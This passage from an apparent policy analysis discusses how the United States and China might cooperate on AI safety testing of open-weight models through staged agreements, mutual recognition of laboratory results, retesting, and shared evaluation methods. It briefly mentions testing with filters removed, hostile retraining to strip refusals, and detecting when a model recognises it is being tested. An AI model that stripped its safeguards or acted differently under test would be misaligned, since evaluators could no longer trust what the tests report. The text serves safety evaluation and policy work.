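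Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments proceed in stages. They would begin with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then add a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with an alert channel. This is easier because neither country has to change its developers' conduct, but it leaves the channel with no agreed rules to enforce.

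China's attitude to slowing development is another obstacle. Its foreign ministry dismissed American technology leaders' calls to pace AI for safety as "fear-mongering". An agreement to test models before release might be more acceptable than one to slow down, since a test lasting a few weeks would burden a developer less than a pause of unknown length.

#### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own laws but accepts the other's test results. American and European drug regulators already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, and they began only after assessing each other's inspectors.

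The United States and China could start by agreeing which dangerous abilities to test and how, including tests with a model's filters off and after hostile retraining. Each country would approve a few laboratories to run the tests. Moonshot would take its next model to an approved Chinese laboratory before publishing the weights, and the United States would accept a pass as meeting a condition for access to its market. Amazon would likewise use an American laboratory to qualify for the Chinese market. Moonshot would not have to give an unreleased model to the US Commerce Department, which would remove a major objection to making market access depend on a safety test.

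The obvious risk is that a laboratory will pass its own country's models too easily. Foreign evaluators could catch this by retesting the published weights. Suppose a Chinese laboratory wrongly passed three models, and American evaluators had a one in five chance of retesting each. Even if every retest found the fault, they would have only a 49 percent chance of catching at least one. Retesting every important model would be better, and there are few enough at the frontier to make that realistic. But the weights would already be public, so retesting would mainly deter laboratories from issuing another false pass.

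Honest laboratories can also disagree, as CAISI and SaferAI did about GLM-5.2's refusals. Governments would therefore have to agree on the wording of requests, the number of attempts and the score that counts as a failure. They would also need a dispute process that neither government controls, such as a panel with members from other countries.

Neither the United States nor China yet requires a test of open-weight models that the other could recognise. The EU is better placed to begin recognising foreign tests, because its law already requires testing of the most capable models. It could accept results from Britain's AISI, for example, and later from Chinese laboratories that followed the same procedure.

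#### Narrow technical cooperation

Governments can exchange testing methods without trusting each other much. They could agree on how to run a model without filters, how long to retrain it to simulate an attacker, or how to tell when it has detected a test. They could also warn each other about specific flaws and adopt a standard form for reporting incidents.

The two countries would still have to keep the test questions private, and perhaps some methods too, since a technique for drawing out a model's full hacking ability could help an army as well as a safety laboratory. Sharing work on safeguards is less risky, because a better way to make refusals hard to remove from open-weight models would help both countries even if they remained rivals.

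Such cooperation would make it harder for governments to dismiss each other's findings, and it requires no treaty or new law, though it would not stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. If the United States and China exchange testing practices, as Bessent described, they could use the exchange to write the common procedure that mutual recognition needs. They could try the procedure first on weights that are already public, such as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because neither developer would have to hand over anything secret.
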